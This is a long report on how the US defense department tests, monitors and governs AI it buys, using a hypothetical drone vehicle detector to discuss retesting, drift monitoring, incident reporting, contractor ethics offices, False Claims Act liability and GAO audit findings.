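The manual took effect in December 2024 and, like the Department's other internal rules, binds a contractor only through the contract. The February 2025 guidebook is advice for government test teams. It is a first release and leaves generative AI to later ones. It also excludes AI that follows rules written by people, such as a route planner with a fixed algorithm, because ordinary software testing works for that.

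Neither document appears to have a successor as of early December 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Department's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and lists no replacement. This is weak evidence because the log omits other documents, including the manual itself.

It also omits two newer publications. The first, the Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), is a companion volume on autonomous systems that the Department of War says addresses the problems of removing human operators. The vehicle detector still has a human operator, so the earlier guidebook fits it better. The second is a manual on cyber developmental testing. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported its release in March. A program office could reasonably require the manual for the detector's ground station.

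CDAO's test frameworks, which the guidebook summarizes at length, divide testing into four areas: the model by itself, the model inside the whole system, the people who use it, and the operational test. CDAO has also funded open-source test software, much of it for image recognition, through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. These tools suit the vehicle detector because they can blur or darken test images to show where detection starts to fail.

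CDAO's material is less certain to stay public. After President Trump ordered a rebrand, the office became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), with a redesigned website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want it to publish as much as CDAO did. The rule books still use the old name. A contractor that relies on any of these documents should save a dated copy.

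In NSPM-11, the White House gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing AI. The deadline was 3 October 2026, and no methods appear to have been published since. The order required them only to send the methods to two White House officials for review, with publication "where appropriate", so a finished set may exist that contractors can't see. Because the work goes through the National Security Agency, the methods may also focus more on tampering than on tasks such as detecting trucks under trees.

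Congress set up a second effort through the 2026 defense act, which Courtney notes required a cross-functional team to be formed by June to write an assessment framework with performance standards and test procedures. The two sets of rules could easily differ. A company can prepare by keeping the result of every trial, with its place, time, weather and software version, instead of just the percentages. It could then recalculate its scores under a new method without repeating the flights.

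### A smaller test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the military services' testing of major weapons and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes delays in delivering weapons to troops to "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions." The order reduced the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

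Part of the cut has since been reversed. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The land warfare group, which would be most likely to oversee an Army ground system, fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five. In a critical letter, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite the same audit for a fall from 126 posts to 30 but don't mention the partial recovery (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

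The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff shortages don't fully explain the drop, since Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) lists program cancellations and mergers among the reasons. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months when the Department ended a support contract.

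These cuts probably matter less to a product like the vehicle detector than they appear to, because the office might never have overseen it. New software often reaches troops by a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. The Army's own test agency would test the detector, although the Army is also the customer.

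Contractors have also lost a convenient source on how similar products failed. By the end of July 2026, the test office had removed its public annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Department said it did this to strengthen operational security. Warren and Norcross reply that the reports were unclassified and that the law requires an unclassified version. In August, POGO, a private watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site but no longer linked, and posted copies.

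### The argument over speed

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy lists authorizations to operate and "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove. Its Barrier Removal Board, set up under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from a statute.

For the vehicle detector, the board could waive nearly all of the rules. For instance, it could waive the manual's rule that testers keep an independent set of test data, because that rule is Department policy. It couldn't waive the law on operational testing of major programs, but that law doesn't apply to small ones. A waiver also doesn't change a signed contract. If requirement R2 is in the contract, the company must still meet 90 percent in each condition until the contracting officer modifies the contract, so the company should get both the waiver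 and the modification in writing.

Courtney objects that the board is reactive. It deals with obstacles one at a time after a project has run into them, and the next project meets the same obstacle. He recommends a standing certification path with several tiers, so that low-risk products wouldn't have to wait behind high-risk ones such as missiles.

There is a strong case for fast approval, because an outdated model can be dangerous too. Suppose an enemy starts hiding trucks under a new kind of netting, and the share of them the detector finds falls from 92 to 70 percent. The company retrains the detector and restores the old rate. If Army drones pass 100 such trucks a month, each month of waiting for approval means about 22 more missed trucks, or 132 over a six-month authorization. Officials may have to answer for approving a faulty update, but none has to sign for the trucks missed during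 the wait, so they have a natural bias towards delay. Early use should also bring feedback from operators "within days not years", according to the strategy.

The case against speed starts with the same example, which supports speed only if the retrained version is better. The test is supposed to find out whether it is. User feedback is also a poor substitute for testing here, because an operator doesn't see the truck that the detector failed to mark, whereas a chatbot user can often see a bad answer. These systems are also no longer experiments. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury.

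The strategy's aim of deploying new models within 30 days of public release illustrates the conflict. It was written for commercial models and doesn't apply to the detector, which has no public release, but a program office could adopt the same limit. If a test range can stage 12 trials a day, all 174 trials for R2 take 15 days, while the authorization takes three to six months. Skipping the trials would save only two weeks, so shortening the authorization would help more. The strategy has a sensible way to do this, which is for one official to accept another's authorization instead of starting again.

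### Monitoring a fielded detector

A detector can get worse without any change to its software. Farmers may buy new trucks, the enemy may change its paint, or dust may scratch the lenses. Engineers call a change in the incoming data "data drift". The manual requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of drift, and support for alerts and for returning to earlier versions. It leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to the program.

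Some signs are easy to collect automatically, such as the number of marks per hour, the average confidence score and the share of marks that operators reject. None of these shows how many vehicles the system missed, but a change in any of them is a reason to look closer. The change may only mean that the drone has moved to a busier road.

To measure how many vehicles the detector misses, a person has to watch the video. Each month an analyst could review recorded flights until they have found 50 military vehicles, then check how many of those the detector marked. A detector that meets its 90 percent requirement should mark about 45. If the unit raises an alarm at 40 or fewer, a detector that still marks 90 percent will cause a false alarm only about once in three and a half years. One that has dropped to 75 percent will set off the alarm in the first month about 84 percent of the time. The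 vehicles should come from many different flights. The check will somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the analyst will also miss the best-hidden vehicles.

The company can't do this alone because the video is stored on a military network. The contract has to specify who reviews it, who pays, and what the company receives. Otherwise, the company may learn about a fault only when the Army complains.

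### Incident reports

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, whether caused by an attack or a malfunction. The published text does not use the term again, but the memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may contain the related duties.

The definition has a gap as well. Take the farmer whom a patrol stopped because of a wrong mark. If the detector is still within its 5 percent limit for false marks, its performance hasn't degraded, so this might not count as an incident. The contract should therefore list the events that both sides must report. For the vehicle detector, these could be:

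- a stop command that doesn't work, reported within 24 hours, with the detector off until someone finds the cause;
- any action against a civilian vehicle that followed from a mark, reported within 24 hours;
- signs that someone has tampered with the software or its data, reported at once to the network's security staff;
- a monthly check at or below the alarm threshold, reported within three days.

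In every case the unit should save the log, the video and the software version before anyone restarts the system. The contract should also specify who may take the system out of use. A commander can switch off the detector in one unit, but someone in the program office needs the authority to withdraw a version from every unit, including on weekends.

### Which updates need new tests

The manual requires the program manager to set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. It mentions new sensors, new data and changing threats as reasons to evaluate a system again, but has no table of changes and tests. The program office and the company can write one before the first delivery, when neither is in a hurry to release an update. For the vehicle detector it might look like this:

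| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New colours or text on the display | Operators' handling of wrong marks (R1) and the stop command (R5) |
| Lower confidence setting | Detection and false marks (R2 and R4) on stored video, then R1 and R5 |
| Retrained model | R2 in all six conditions, R4 and R5; R1 if the false marks look different |
| New camera | Everything, with new flights, because the stored video came from the old camera |
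| Use over snow | A new condition with its own 29 trials |

A company is most likely to object to repeating all the trials when it has retrained a model. Suppose version 2.3 of the detector passed all 174 trials, 29 in each condition. By then the company had 80,000 training images, 16,000 of them from forest. Units in the desert now report that the detector has missed trucks, so the company adds 20,000 desert images and trains version 2.4. It offers to repeat only the 58 desert trials, by day and by night, and argues that nothing else has changed.

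But retraining can also change the results in forest, because the model uses the same learned numbers to process every image. Training generally reduces the average error across all images, and forest's share of them has fallen from 20 to 16 percent, so mistakes in forest now count for less. The model may also learn from the new images to look for a sharp shadow beside each vehicle, which works well on sand but badly under trees.

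Suppose detection in the desert rises from 93 to 98 percent, while detection in forest at night falls from 97 to 88 percent. Testers can't find that drop by running more desert trials, but the 29 trials in forest at night would have a more than 97 percent chance of producing at least one miss.

So the testers need to repeat all 174 trials before anyone can say that version 2.4 meets R2. They can begin with the stored video from the original trials, provided the company has never seen it. Running both versions on it takes a few hours, and any truck that only version 2.3 finds is a warning. If there are no such trucks, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because version 2.3 found every truck in the original trials. The video may therefore happen to contain few difficult trucks, and version 2.4 can probably detect the same kinds easily.

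The new flights come next. If the program office can't spare 15 days for them, it could fly only the desert and forest trials, which take ten days, and rely on stored video for the towns. The desert needs new flights because the company claims an improvement there, and the forest needs them because it was the detector's weakest terrain from the start. In that case, an official should sign off on omitting the town flights, and the model card should state that the town results come from stored video.

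The contract may not support any of this. R4 applies to "each release", but R2 requires only that "the software" find 90 percent, so the company could argue that version 2.3 already met that requirement. Before signing, the program office should add "each release" to R2 and specify who pays for the flights.

If version 2.4 fails in forest, the Army could still use the improvement by loading version 2.4 for desert missions and keeping version 2.3 for the rest. It would then have to maintain two versions and make sure that crews load the right one. Meanwhile, the company can retrain with more forest images to produce version 2.5, but the new version's desert results would be as uncertain as version 2.4's forest results were.

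## Giving someone in the company the job

Someone in the company has to be able to hold back version 2.4 of the vehicle detector, and the project manager shouldn't decide alone. The new version has just missed four of 29 trucks in forest at night, in a test that allows no misses. But the desert units want the update this week, and the project manager's bonus depends on delivering it on time.

Contractors give this job to different people. The table shows the usual arrangements, which a large company may combine.

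| Arrangement | What it decides | When a project reaches it | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Responsible AI office | Company rules, templates, and which projects need a closer look | At the bid, then at set stages | Only if company policy requires its signature |
| Review board of senior staff | Hard cases, such as a new use or a serious remaining risk | When a manager or the central office refers it | Usually, if it sees the project before the company signs a contract |
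| Engineers placed in product teams | Everyday design choices | From the first design | Rarely, since the project manager runs the team |
| Existing safety, quality, legal or export office | Whether the product meets the rules that office already enforces | At that office's existing checks | Often, but only on its own subject |

A central office can make every project count detected trucks the same way. But if its staff know the vehicle detector only from a form, they will probably miss any problem the form doesn't cover.

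Boards are suited to questions that no test can settle, such as whether to adapt the detector for an armed drone. Their power depends largely on when they first see a project. The company would lose some business by declining to bid, but stopping work after signing a contract could put it in default, so a board that sees the project only after the contract is signed has few real choices.

An engineer on the product team is most likely to notice that the stop command leaves ten marks in the queue. But if the project manager sets that engineer's workload and pay, objecting to a release takes courage. The company can reduce this problem by having the engineer report to the central office.

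Existing offices often have power that newer ones lack. An export compliance officer can hold a delivery to Britain until the company has any licence it needs, because exporting without one can be a crime. But that officer checks who will receive the software and has no reason to ask how often it marks farm trucks. A company of 40 people could sensibly extend the quality manager's job, so that no release goes out until the manager has signed that it meets R1 to R5.

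### What the companies publish

According to *Pioneer Innovative Products*, Lockheed Martin has an AI Ethics Advisory Committee with members from every business area. The committee oversees the design, development, deployment and internal use of AI. It works under an executive steering committee, and the senior executives for engineering and for ethics share top-level responsibility. The company also has an internal policy on ethical AI. *Pioneer Innovative Products* doesn't explain how a project reaches the advisory committee or whether the committee can stop one.

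The company's public goal is to bring every new project into its AI Factory, a shared platform for training, deploying and maintaining AI. Such a platform could record versions and test results automatically, which would help with a requirement like R3. But the goal is measured by how many projects use the platform, so the company could reach 100 percent without anyone checking performance in forest. In its 2021 progress report, Lockheed Martin instead aimed to train all its AI developers in applying ethical principles by 2025. It was writing a playbook and planned to try out the training in late 2022. The current page doesn't mention the result.

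Lockheed Martin's job advertisement *AI Governance Senior Manager* (2025) begins by mentioning the "reliable, safe and ethical deployment" of the company's AI products. The listed duties are building relations with standards bodies, representing the company at their meetings and working with internal groups on standards. This work is useful because a standard may later appear in a contract, but none of these duties would let the manager hold back a product release.

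In July 2022 Northrop Grumman made Amanda Muller, a systems engineer, its chief of responsible technology, responsible for AI processes, tools and policies across the company, according to GovCon Wire's *Amanda Muller Promoted to Northrop Chief of Responsible Technology* (2022). That autumn, Hahn, Muller and colleagues wrote in *Delivering the Promise of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* that the company was using governance software from Credo AI and extending its automated software process to document how teams develop, test and monitor AI. They also stressed keeping records of where data came from and how changes in the data affect a model.

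*Northrop Grumman AI Development Aligns with U.S. DoD Ethics Principles*, published by Defense Advancement, describes the most concrete practice. It reports that Northrop Grumman built tools to keep an unalterable log of where data came from. For the vehicle detector, such a log would show when the 20,000 desert images arrived and whether anyone changed their labels afterwards, and a customer could ask to see it. Bruce Swett, the company's chief AI architect, told Robinson in *AI Ethics*, an article on the company's website, that AI "must be continually retested" as engineers modify it. That is the right rule for version 2.4, though neither source gives an example of a release that failed its retest.

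Booz Allen Hamilton, a services firm, divides the work among specialists. Its undated *Keeping AI Safe, Transparent, and Accountable* introduces a director of AI governance, a deputy general counsel and a chief AI ethics advisor. In its guiding principles, Booz Allen promises to manage risk in deployed systems "within the scope of its control and contractual responsibility". This limit is important for a buyer because once the Army runs the detector on its own network, a company working under that rule would stop checking it unless the contract paid for monitoring.

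At the older manufacturers RTX and BAE Systems, existing offices have taken on AI. RTX's *Our Responsibility* lists policies on human rights and conflict minerals but none on AI, though the company may have an internal one. According to RTX's *Data Security and Privacy*, specialists in product AI work with colleagues from safety, legal and other departments on product cybersecurity. Such a group might well catch someone tampering with the detector's weights, but it would be less likely to notice the shortage of forest images, which isn't a security problem.

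Paul Lewis directed ethics and business conduct for one sector of BAE Systems Inc. when he wrote *Challenges of DoD's Ethical Principles for AI* for Federal News Network in 2020. He asked for clearer definitions of "appropriate" and "unintended bias". He also reported that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had made the principles "applicable standards" in requests for proposals, including the one for the contract that Booz Allen won that May, which suggests that the 2020 wording was more than a passing mention. The article shows that an ethics office was studying the principles, but it doesn't show that BAE had changed a product because of them.

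Palantir, which sells data and AI software, does much of its ethics work by building features into its product. Its Privacy and Civil Liberties team includes engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and it helped set up an ethics hotline for employees, according to Fortune (2026). In a job advertisement, Palantir says the team's engineers turn legal and ethical requirements into software. Palantir's *AI ethics and governance* documents the resulting features: approval steps, audit logs, separate test results for parts of a dataset, and a way to return to an earlier model. A customer could use these to compare the vehicle detector's results in forest and desert, then require a signature before a new version goes live. The features are better evidence than a list of values because a buyer can try them, but the customer decides whether to turn most of them on.

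Shield AI, which makes software that flies military aircraft, relies on the Department's rules. Its general counsel, former Marine attack pilot Jim Carlson, argues in *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War* (2023) that the law of war and Directive 3000.09 already provide a sound basis. He gives the example of a weapon that hits a location only if it confirms an enemy vehicle there, and otherwise aborts. A pilot with a laser-guided missile has no such option, so the software could protect civilians. Carlson accepts that the software will sometimes be wrong, but he doesn't describe who at Shield AI measures how often it makes errors, or who could stop a release because of them.

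Pryon, a smaller supplier of AI software, goes through the Toolkit's steps one by one in a post that promotes its product. It reports that it agrees criteria for success and failure with each customer and holds quarterly reviews after deployment. Those are good practices, but the post is Pryon's account of its own work and includes no completed assessment. Pryon also says it labels content to "eliminate bias", which no labelling process can guarantee. A buyer should ask for the worksheet from a finished project, with the customer's name removed if necessary.

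| Company | Latest sign that the arrangement stands | Published evidence that anyone applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Page updated in May 2026 | Executives review progress, but no results |
| Northrop Grumman | Ethics article in a copy of the website from April 2026; chief's post reported in 2022 | Names its tools, but no project results |
| RTX | List of policies online in August 2026 | None on AI ethics |
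| Booz Allen | Principles online in July 2026 | None from a named project |
| Palantir | Product documentation online in August 2026 | Features that customers can inspect |
| Shield AI | Article online in September 2026 | None |

The 2026 copy of Northrop Grumman's *AI Ethics* can't show whether the company still has a chief of responsible technology.

### Work that an office changed or refused

Public cases of contractors refusing work are scarce. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) says that it regularly turns down work that doesn't fit its values, and that it assesses risks when it takes on a customer, when it designs a use with an existing customer, and when it makes product decisions. The best time to refuse is at the first of these stages. But Palantir names no refused customer or project in the letter, and says its contracts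 limit what it can disclose. Some refusals probably have to stay secret, but the company could still publish how many there were each year and at which stage.

In the same letter, Palantir says it began building principles from the law of war into its defense software several years ago, before any customer required it. Palantir is claiming that an office changed the work, but an outsider can't judge how much without details of the features.

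A member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties team was less confident about what such features can do. At an internal question session in February 2026, the employee said that a sufficiently malicious customer was "basically impossible to prevent at the moment", according to Attack of the Fanboy's summary of a WIRED investigation. Techdirt's *Palantir Workers Are Finally Noticing The Skulls On Their Caps* takes the remark as proof that the team is "window dressing". That goes too far, because an audit log can deter a careless user and help an investigator, even if it can't stop a determined user. But this depends on someone in the customer's organisation reading the log, which the team can't require.

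EFF makes a different objection, that Palantir relies heavily on legal compliance, which isn't a human rights standard. Palantir says its assessments treat the law as only a minimum. It could settle part of this disagreement by describing one lawful project that it had refused.

The clearest refusal came from Anthropic, a commercial lab, which declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, as Human Rights Watch describes. A company can also refuse a category of work in advance, as the drone maker Skydio did by publishing a commitment not to put weapons on its drones. An engineer can apply that rule without consulting a board. The rule limits what Skydio builds rather than what the Army may do with a drone it has bought, so it probably doesn't conflict with an "any lawful use" clause. Skydio also promises to take measures if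 its products fall into the wrong hands, which is harder to reconcile with the 2026 rules. If the measure is a remote shutdown, NSPM-11 may require the company to remove it from drones that troops depend on.

### Why companies pay for this work

The most direct reason to give someone this job is to win contracts. Hahn and colleagues called the Department's 2022 Pathway "required reading" for defense companies because it showed where acquisition was heading. Some firms also sell governance to others. Booz Allen (2023) announced an investment in Credo AI, whose software Northrop Grumman was using, and now sells a governance platform with Credo AI.

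Booz Allen's *Responsible SI, Quantified* also advertises an "Ethical ATO", a scored assessment of a system's ethical risks. ATO usually stands for authorization to operate, which the assessment doesn't replace. A program office that buys a detector and its ethics assessment from the same company should have somebody else check the assessment.

Legal liability is a stronger reason to give someone the job once a contract contains duties that a tester can check. Under the False Claims Act, a company "knowingly" makes a false claim if it knows the claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the truth. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to defraud it. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the company's own beliefs matter, even if a lawyer later finds a reasonable reading of the rules that would have allowed its conduct. An internal email that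 shows what the company believed can therefore decide a case.

Suppose the company must certify that each release passed all 174 trials. The test engineer reports the four misses in forest, but the project manager signs the certificate anyway and the company sends an invoice. If a court puts the government's loss at $500,000, the company could owe $1.5 million under the False Claims Act, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who sues on the government's behalf can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, which would be $225,000 to $450,000 of the $1.5 million. The act also protects employees from retaliation. Courts have disagreed since 2024 about whether the Constitution allows such private suits, but the government can bring the case itself.

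An office with access to the test results could stop that certificate. If it found the problem afterwards, the company could still report itself, and if it did so within 30 days and cooperated fully, it might owe double the loss instead of triple. Some managers will respond to this risk by telling staff not to put concerns in writing, but that makes problems harder to fix and may itself look like deliberate avoidance.

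The act gives much less support to vague commitments. A company's website statement that it is "committed to responsible AI" doesn't request payment, and it is probably too general to prove false. A specific statement in a proposal is riskier. If the company wrote that an independent board approves every release when no such board exists, and that statement helped it win, the government could argue that the company obtained the whole contract by deception. Whoever runs the office should therefore read the proposal before the company submits it.

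Reputation and pressure from staff are harder to measure. In May 2025, 13 former Palantir employees condemned the company's work with the Trump administration, weeks after it reached a $30 million deal with the immigration agency ICE. One of them had worked on the privacy and civil liberties team, according to NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025). Ten months later, Palantir was still defending its work for ICE. The case concerns immigration rather than defense work, but it suggests that protests by former employees don't easily persuade a company with a committed customer. Current staff have more influence, particularly engineers who would be hard to replace.

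The cost of delay weighs against all of these reasons. If a team of 15 people costing $1,000 a day each waits ten working days for approval, the company loses $150,000, less the value of any useful work they do in the meantime. Managers will notice that cost and try to avoid the review. Leidos, another services firm, has tried to shorten the wait with software from Trustible. Intelligence Community News' *Leidos and Trustible launch initiative*, based on a February 2026 announcement by Leidos, reports that first trials cut governance processes from weeks to hours, and sometimes minutes.

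Queues and repeated paperwork may have taken up much of those weeks, and cutting both would be a real gain. But software can't watch Army operators judge 50 wrong marks in a few minutes. The announcement has no figures on how often the faster process reached the same decision as the slower one. Leidos could find out by running old projects through the faster process, including some in which reviewers had found serious faults. Leidos could then approve low-risk tools quickly and give its reviewers more time for products like the detector.

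### When the customer stops asking

The Department's January 2026 documents changed its message to contractors. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three coordinated memoranda that set a wartime pace for AI, data and innovation. If solicitations no longer include questions about the five principles, a Responsible AI office set up to answer them will find it harder to defend its budget.

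Work required by a signed contract should survive. The company still has to meet R2, and a false certificate is still illegal. Safety engineers will keep their jobs as long as contracts cite MIL-STD-882E. Voluntary work, such as interviewing operators, filling in the Toolkit's questions and checking false marks by district, is more at risk. So is work at a company whose only standard is the Department's policy. Tseng, of Shield AI, told the Senate that companies selling to the Department are expected to comply with its autonomy rules and that Shield AI builds accordingly. If the Department relaxes those rules, that commitment would not require Shield AI to keep following the older ones.

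It is too early to know how many companies have cut back. Lockheed Martin still listed the five principles in May 2026, and Booz Allen was still selling assessments based partly on them in November, but a company can easily leave a web page up after cutting back. People also move between firms. Geoff Schaefer, once Booz Allen's chief AI ethics advisor, is now vice president of AI strategy and governance at Leidos, according to ExecutiveBiz. In that role, Schaefer promotes automation as a way to strengthen safeguards while speeding up adoption. An office may well survive by offering speed, but its managers may then judge it only by how fast it approves things.

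Sales to other governments give a company another reason to continue the work. A British customer under JSP 936 will still ask for evidence, and collecting it once, during development, is cheaper than reconstructing it for each sale.

### Telling a working office from a nominal one

An outsider should first ask for the written rule on releases. The rule should name the person who must sign off on a release and anyone who can overrule that person. A chief executive can reasonably have the last word, provided the rule requires a written reason. A company may call its board "advisory" even if managers never ignore it, so the outsider should also ask when the board last held back a release.

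Records of changed projects are the best evidence that the review has an effect. If an office has reviewed 200 projects and changed none, the zero-failure rule shows with 95 percent confidence that it changes fewer than 1.5 percent of the projects it sees. This could mean that the company's engineers are exceptionally careful or that the review does very little. Engineers may also have fixed problems in informal talks before the formal review, but then the drafts and version history should show the fixes. The company can also test the office the way R1 tests operators, by slipping in a model card with the forest results missing and seeing whether anyone asks for them.

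The reporting line matters because whoever sets a reviewer's pay has influence over the reviewer. A reviewer who reports to the head of sales will find it hard to hold a release that completes a large order. Reporting to the general counsel or the head of ethics is better, though not ideal. A lawyer's job is to protect the company, and a false mark on a farmer's truck may create no legal liability for the company. Lockheed Martin's division of responsibility between an engineering executive and an ethics executive is reasonable if either can hold a project without the other's agreement.

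The number of reviewers limits how much the office can examine. Three reviewers who each work 220 days a year have 660 days between them. If the company has 150 AI projects and each needs four reviews, that leaves 1.1 days per review. A reviewer can't read the vehicle detector's data card, model card and 174 trial results and talk to an operator in that time. The office would have to choose a few risky projects to review properly, and it should be able to explain how it chooses them.

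Journalists and investors will rarely get answers to these questions, but a program office can require answers in the contract. It could add a record of the company's internal review of each release to the list of data deliverables. For version 2.4, the record would show who saw the four misses, what they decided, and who, if anyone, overruled them.

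## What audits have found

The public audits of Responsible AI in the US military have so far examined the government offices that buy and oversee AI, not the companies that build it. They still matter to contractors, because a company rarely gets paid for a test or a record that its customer didn't ask for.

The fullest of these audits is the review that GAO published on 14 October 2026, after a Senate committee asked for it in 2024.

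### Ten projects in the summer of 2025

Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten of the Department's components about one use of AI each. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Eisner reports that the projects included weapons for target recognition and for countering camouflage, which resemble the vehicle detector.

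| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

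Bot Mutiny's account of the review and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) both give the figures on oversight. The other figures come from EconoTimes.

The answers about requirements matter most to a contractor. In 2021 Hicks made it a tenet that Responsible AI should be incorporated into all applicable AI requirements. Four years later, a company working on one of those four projects would still have had little reason to set a minimum detection rate for forested areas, unless its own engineers thought of it or another rule required it.

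But the survey may understate what those four contracts contained. The tenets are areas of work, such as governance and the workforce. The vehicle detector's requirement R2, which calls for 90 percent detection in each of six conditions, mentions none of them, so an official could honestly say that it matches no tenet, even though it is a better safeguard than most sentences about Responsible AI. An official could also count a clause that nobody can check, such as "the contractor shall follow the Department's AI principles," as a match.

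Monitoring costs money and needs access to data, so the contract normally has to provide for it. If a program office doesn't know whether monitoring will happen, it probably hasn't arranged any. For the vehicle detector, that would mean nobody is paid to review the recorded video each month, and detection could fall from 90 to 75 percent unnoticed. The Department's instruction on mission software, in force since September 2026, requires components to monitor the AI they use, so GAO might get different answers today.

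The four components that had identified no operational risks may have looked and found none, or may not have looked. Finding none is at least plausible for a tool that sorts office documents, but would be hard to believe for a target recogniser, because every learned detector misses some targets.

The figures on oversight look better, but a body set up "in guidance" is one that a document provides for, and it may never have met or changed a project.

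GAO cautions that its results don't show how common any of this is. The ten projects weren't a random sample, so the uncertainty is even greater than it would be for a random one, where four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The survey also took place before Hegseth told the Department to put speed first in his January 2026 strategy, so its results can't show what the strategy has changed.

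### The office that leads the work

The Responsible AI Working Council has been the Department's forum for these questions since May 2021. CDAO officials told GAO that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because of other work, including the generative AI version of the Toolkit and a government-wide project on AI risk.

Officials at four components told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what other components did. The Joint Staff struggled to coordinate work under the 2022 Pathway.

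CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, a figure that Oliverio also reports. A 2023 memo had authorized the posts, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. Three people would together have less than two working days a year for each of the 378 reported uses of AI, and officials believe the real number of uses is higher. The components review projects, so the division isn't expected to review every one, but a program office that wants its help wording a requirement may wait a long time.

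In April 2026, CDAO's records listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as unfinished. The Pathway had also promised an Acquisition Toolkit with standard wording for solicitations and standard clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights, but it was still under development in September 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The toolkit's absence helps explain why program offices still write their own terms, and why a bidder can find a precise requirement in one solicitation and only the names of the five principles in the next.

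In October, GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter setting its roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and that CDAO address the division's staffing needs. The Department agreed to both recommendations by email, and both were still open later that month. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out older recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce.

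The two recommendations are sensible but modest. GAO warns that the council could lapse again without a charter. But even with a charter and monthly meetings, the council would not ensure that program offices add requirements to their contracts.

### The Inspector General's evaluation

The DoD Inspector General had reported related problems two years earlier in its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024). The evaluators planned to examine how CDAO makes policy and how it buys AI. They found enough problems with the policy work that they dropped the review of AI purchasing, which was more likely to reveal something about contractors, and said only that they would consider evaluating it later.

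CDAO's charter was due by 1 June 2022 and was still a draft in June 2024. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy. More than 60 official documents still assigned responsibilities to the four offices that had merged to form CDAO, and the drafts dealt with only six of those documents. CDAO and the Department's Chief Information Officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, so both worried that their responsibilities overlapped.

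If a solicitation for the vehicle detector cites a document that tells projects to consult the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which closed in 2022, the company has to ask the contracting officer to state in an amendment who now has the authority. CDAO's recent renaming as the Super Intelligence Office could easily create more outdated references.

CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the Inspector General's recommendations. It proposed the Department's "organizationally siloed structure" as a different explanation for uneven progress. The Inspector General rejected that wording because the evaluation hadn't studied this explanation and had no evidence for it. The difficulties that components later described to GAO give CDAO's explanation some support.

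### Lessons that nobody had to write down

In April 2026, GAO published a study of 13 AI purchases by four agencies, based on 44 contracts and agreements. The Department made four of the purchases. None of the agencies required officials to record what they had learned from buying AI, and officials said they hadn't done so systematically for that reason.

The most useful case for a contractor is Maven, which searches images and video for possible targets that people then assess. Officials told GAO that the Department first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. They then found that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliveries. So officials on one of the Department's best-known AI projects had no agreed standard for judging the vendors' work, though this doesn't show that the work was poor. They added performance requirements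 for the models to later contracts.

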